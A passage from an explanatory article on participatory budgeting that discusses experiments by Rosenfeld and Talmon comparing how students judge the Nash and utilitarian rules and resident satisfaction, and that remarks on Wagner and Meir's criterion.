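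None of the rules on offer minimised the gap, but the students also ranked three aims by importance. One was "Equalizing the revenue boost among the stores". Rosenfeld and Talmon meant this to describe the Nash rule, but it describes the smallest-gap criterion better. Its average rank was 2.2 in Israel and 2.3 in Poland, about the same as for not neglecting any shop. Raising the mall's total revenue ranked well ahead, averaging 1.45 and 1.5.

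These answers may not apply to a city. A mall manager has a commercial reason to care about total revenue, and the researchers deliberately avoided the word "fairness" when describing the task. The students' rankings also matched their choices poorly. They ranked total revenue first but chose the Nash rule's projects at least as often as the utilitarian rule's. A city that asked residents only about principles could therefore end up with a budget they wouldn't have picked.

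Even people who want a small gap may disagree with the city about how to measure it. In a second experiment, 80 students chose projects for a block of flats after seeing which ones each resident approved of. Rosenfeld and Talmon used the choices to infer how the students judged a resident's satisfaction. The options came from the utilitarian rule for half of the students and from the Nash rule for the other half.

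| Measure of a resident's satisfaction | Utilitarian options | Nash options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approved projects funded | 49% | 38.3% |
| Whether any approved project is funded | 40.5% | 5.8% |
| Money spent on approved projects | 3.3% | 21.6% |
| Square root of that money | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Cost of the most expensive approved project | 2% | 15% |

The number of projects was the most popular measure of satisfaction in both groups, although it ignores the projects' costs. Students who measure satisfaction this way might see a large gap in a budget that gives everyone equal satisfaction according to the city's benefit functions.

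All of these experiments concern people with known payoffs, whereas Wagner and Meir's criterion also counts possible voters who may not exist. If all the residents of the city with 49 million care equally about its three services, neither the equitable nor the utilitarian budget creates a gap between them, but the utilitarian budget gives each of them a satisfaction of 8.7 instead of 6. Even people who dislike inequality would have no reason to choose the equitable budget unless they also cared about residents who don't exist.
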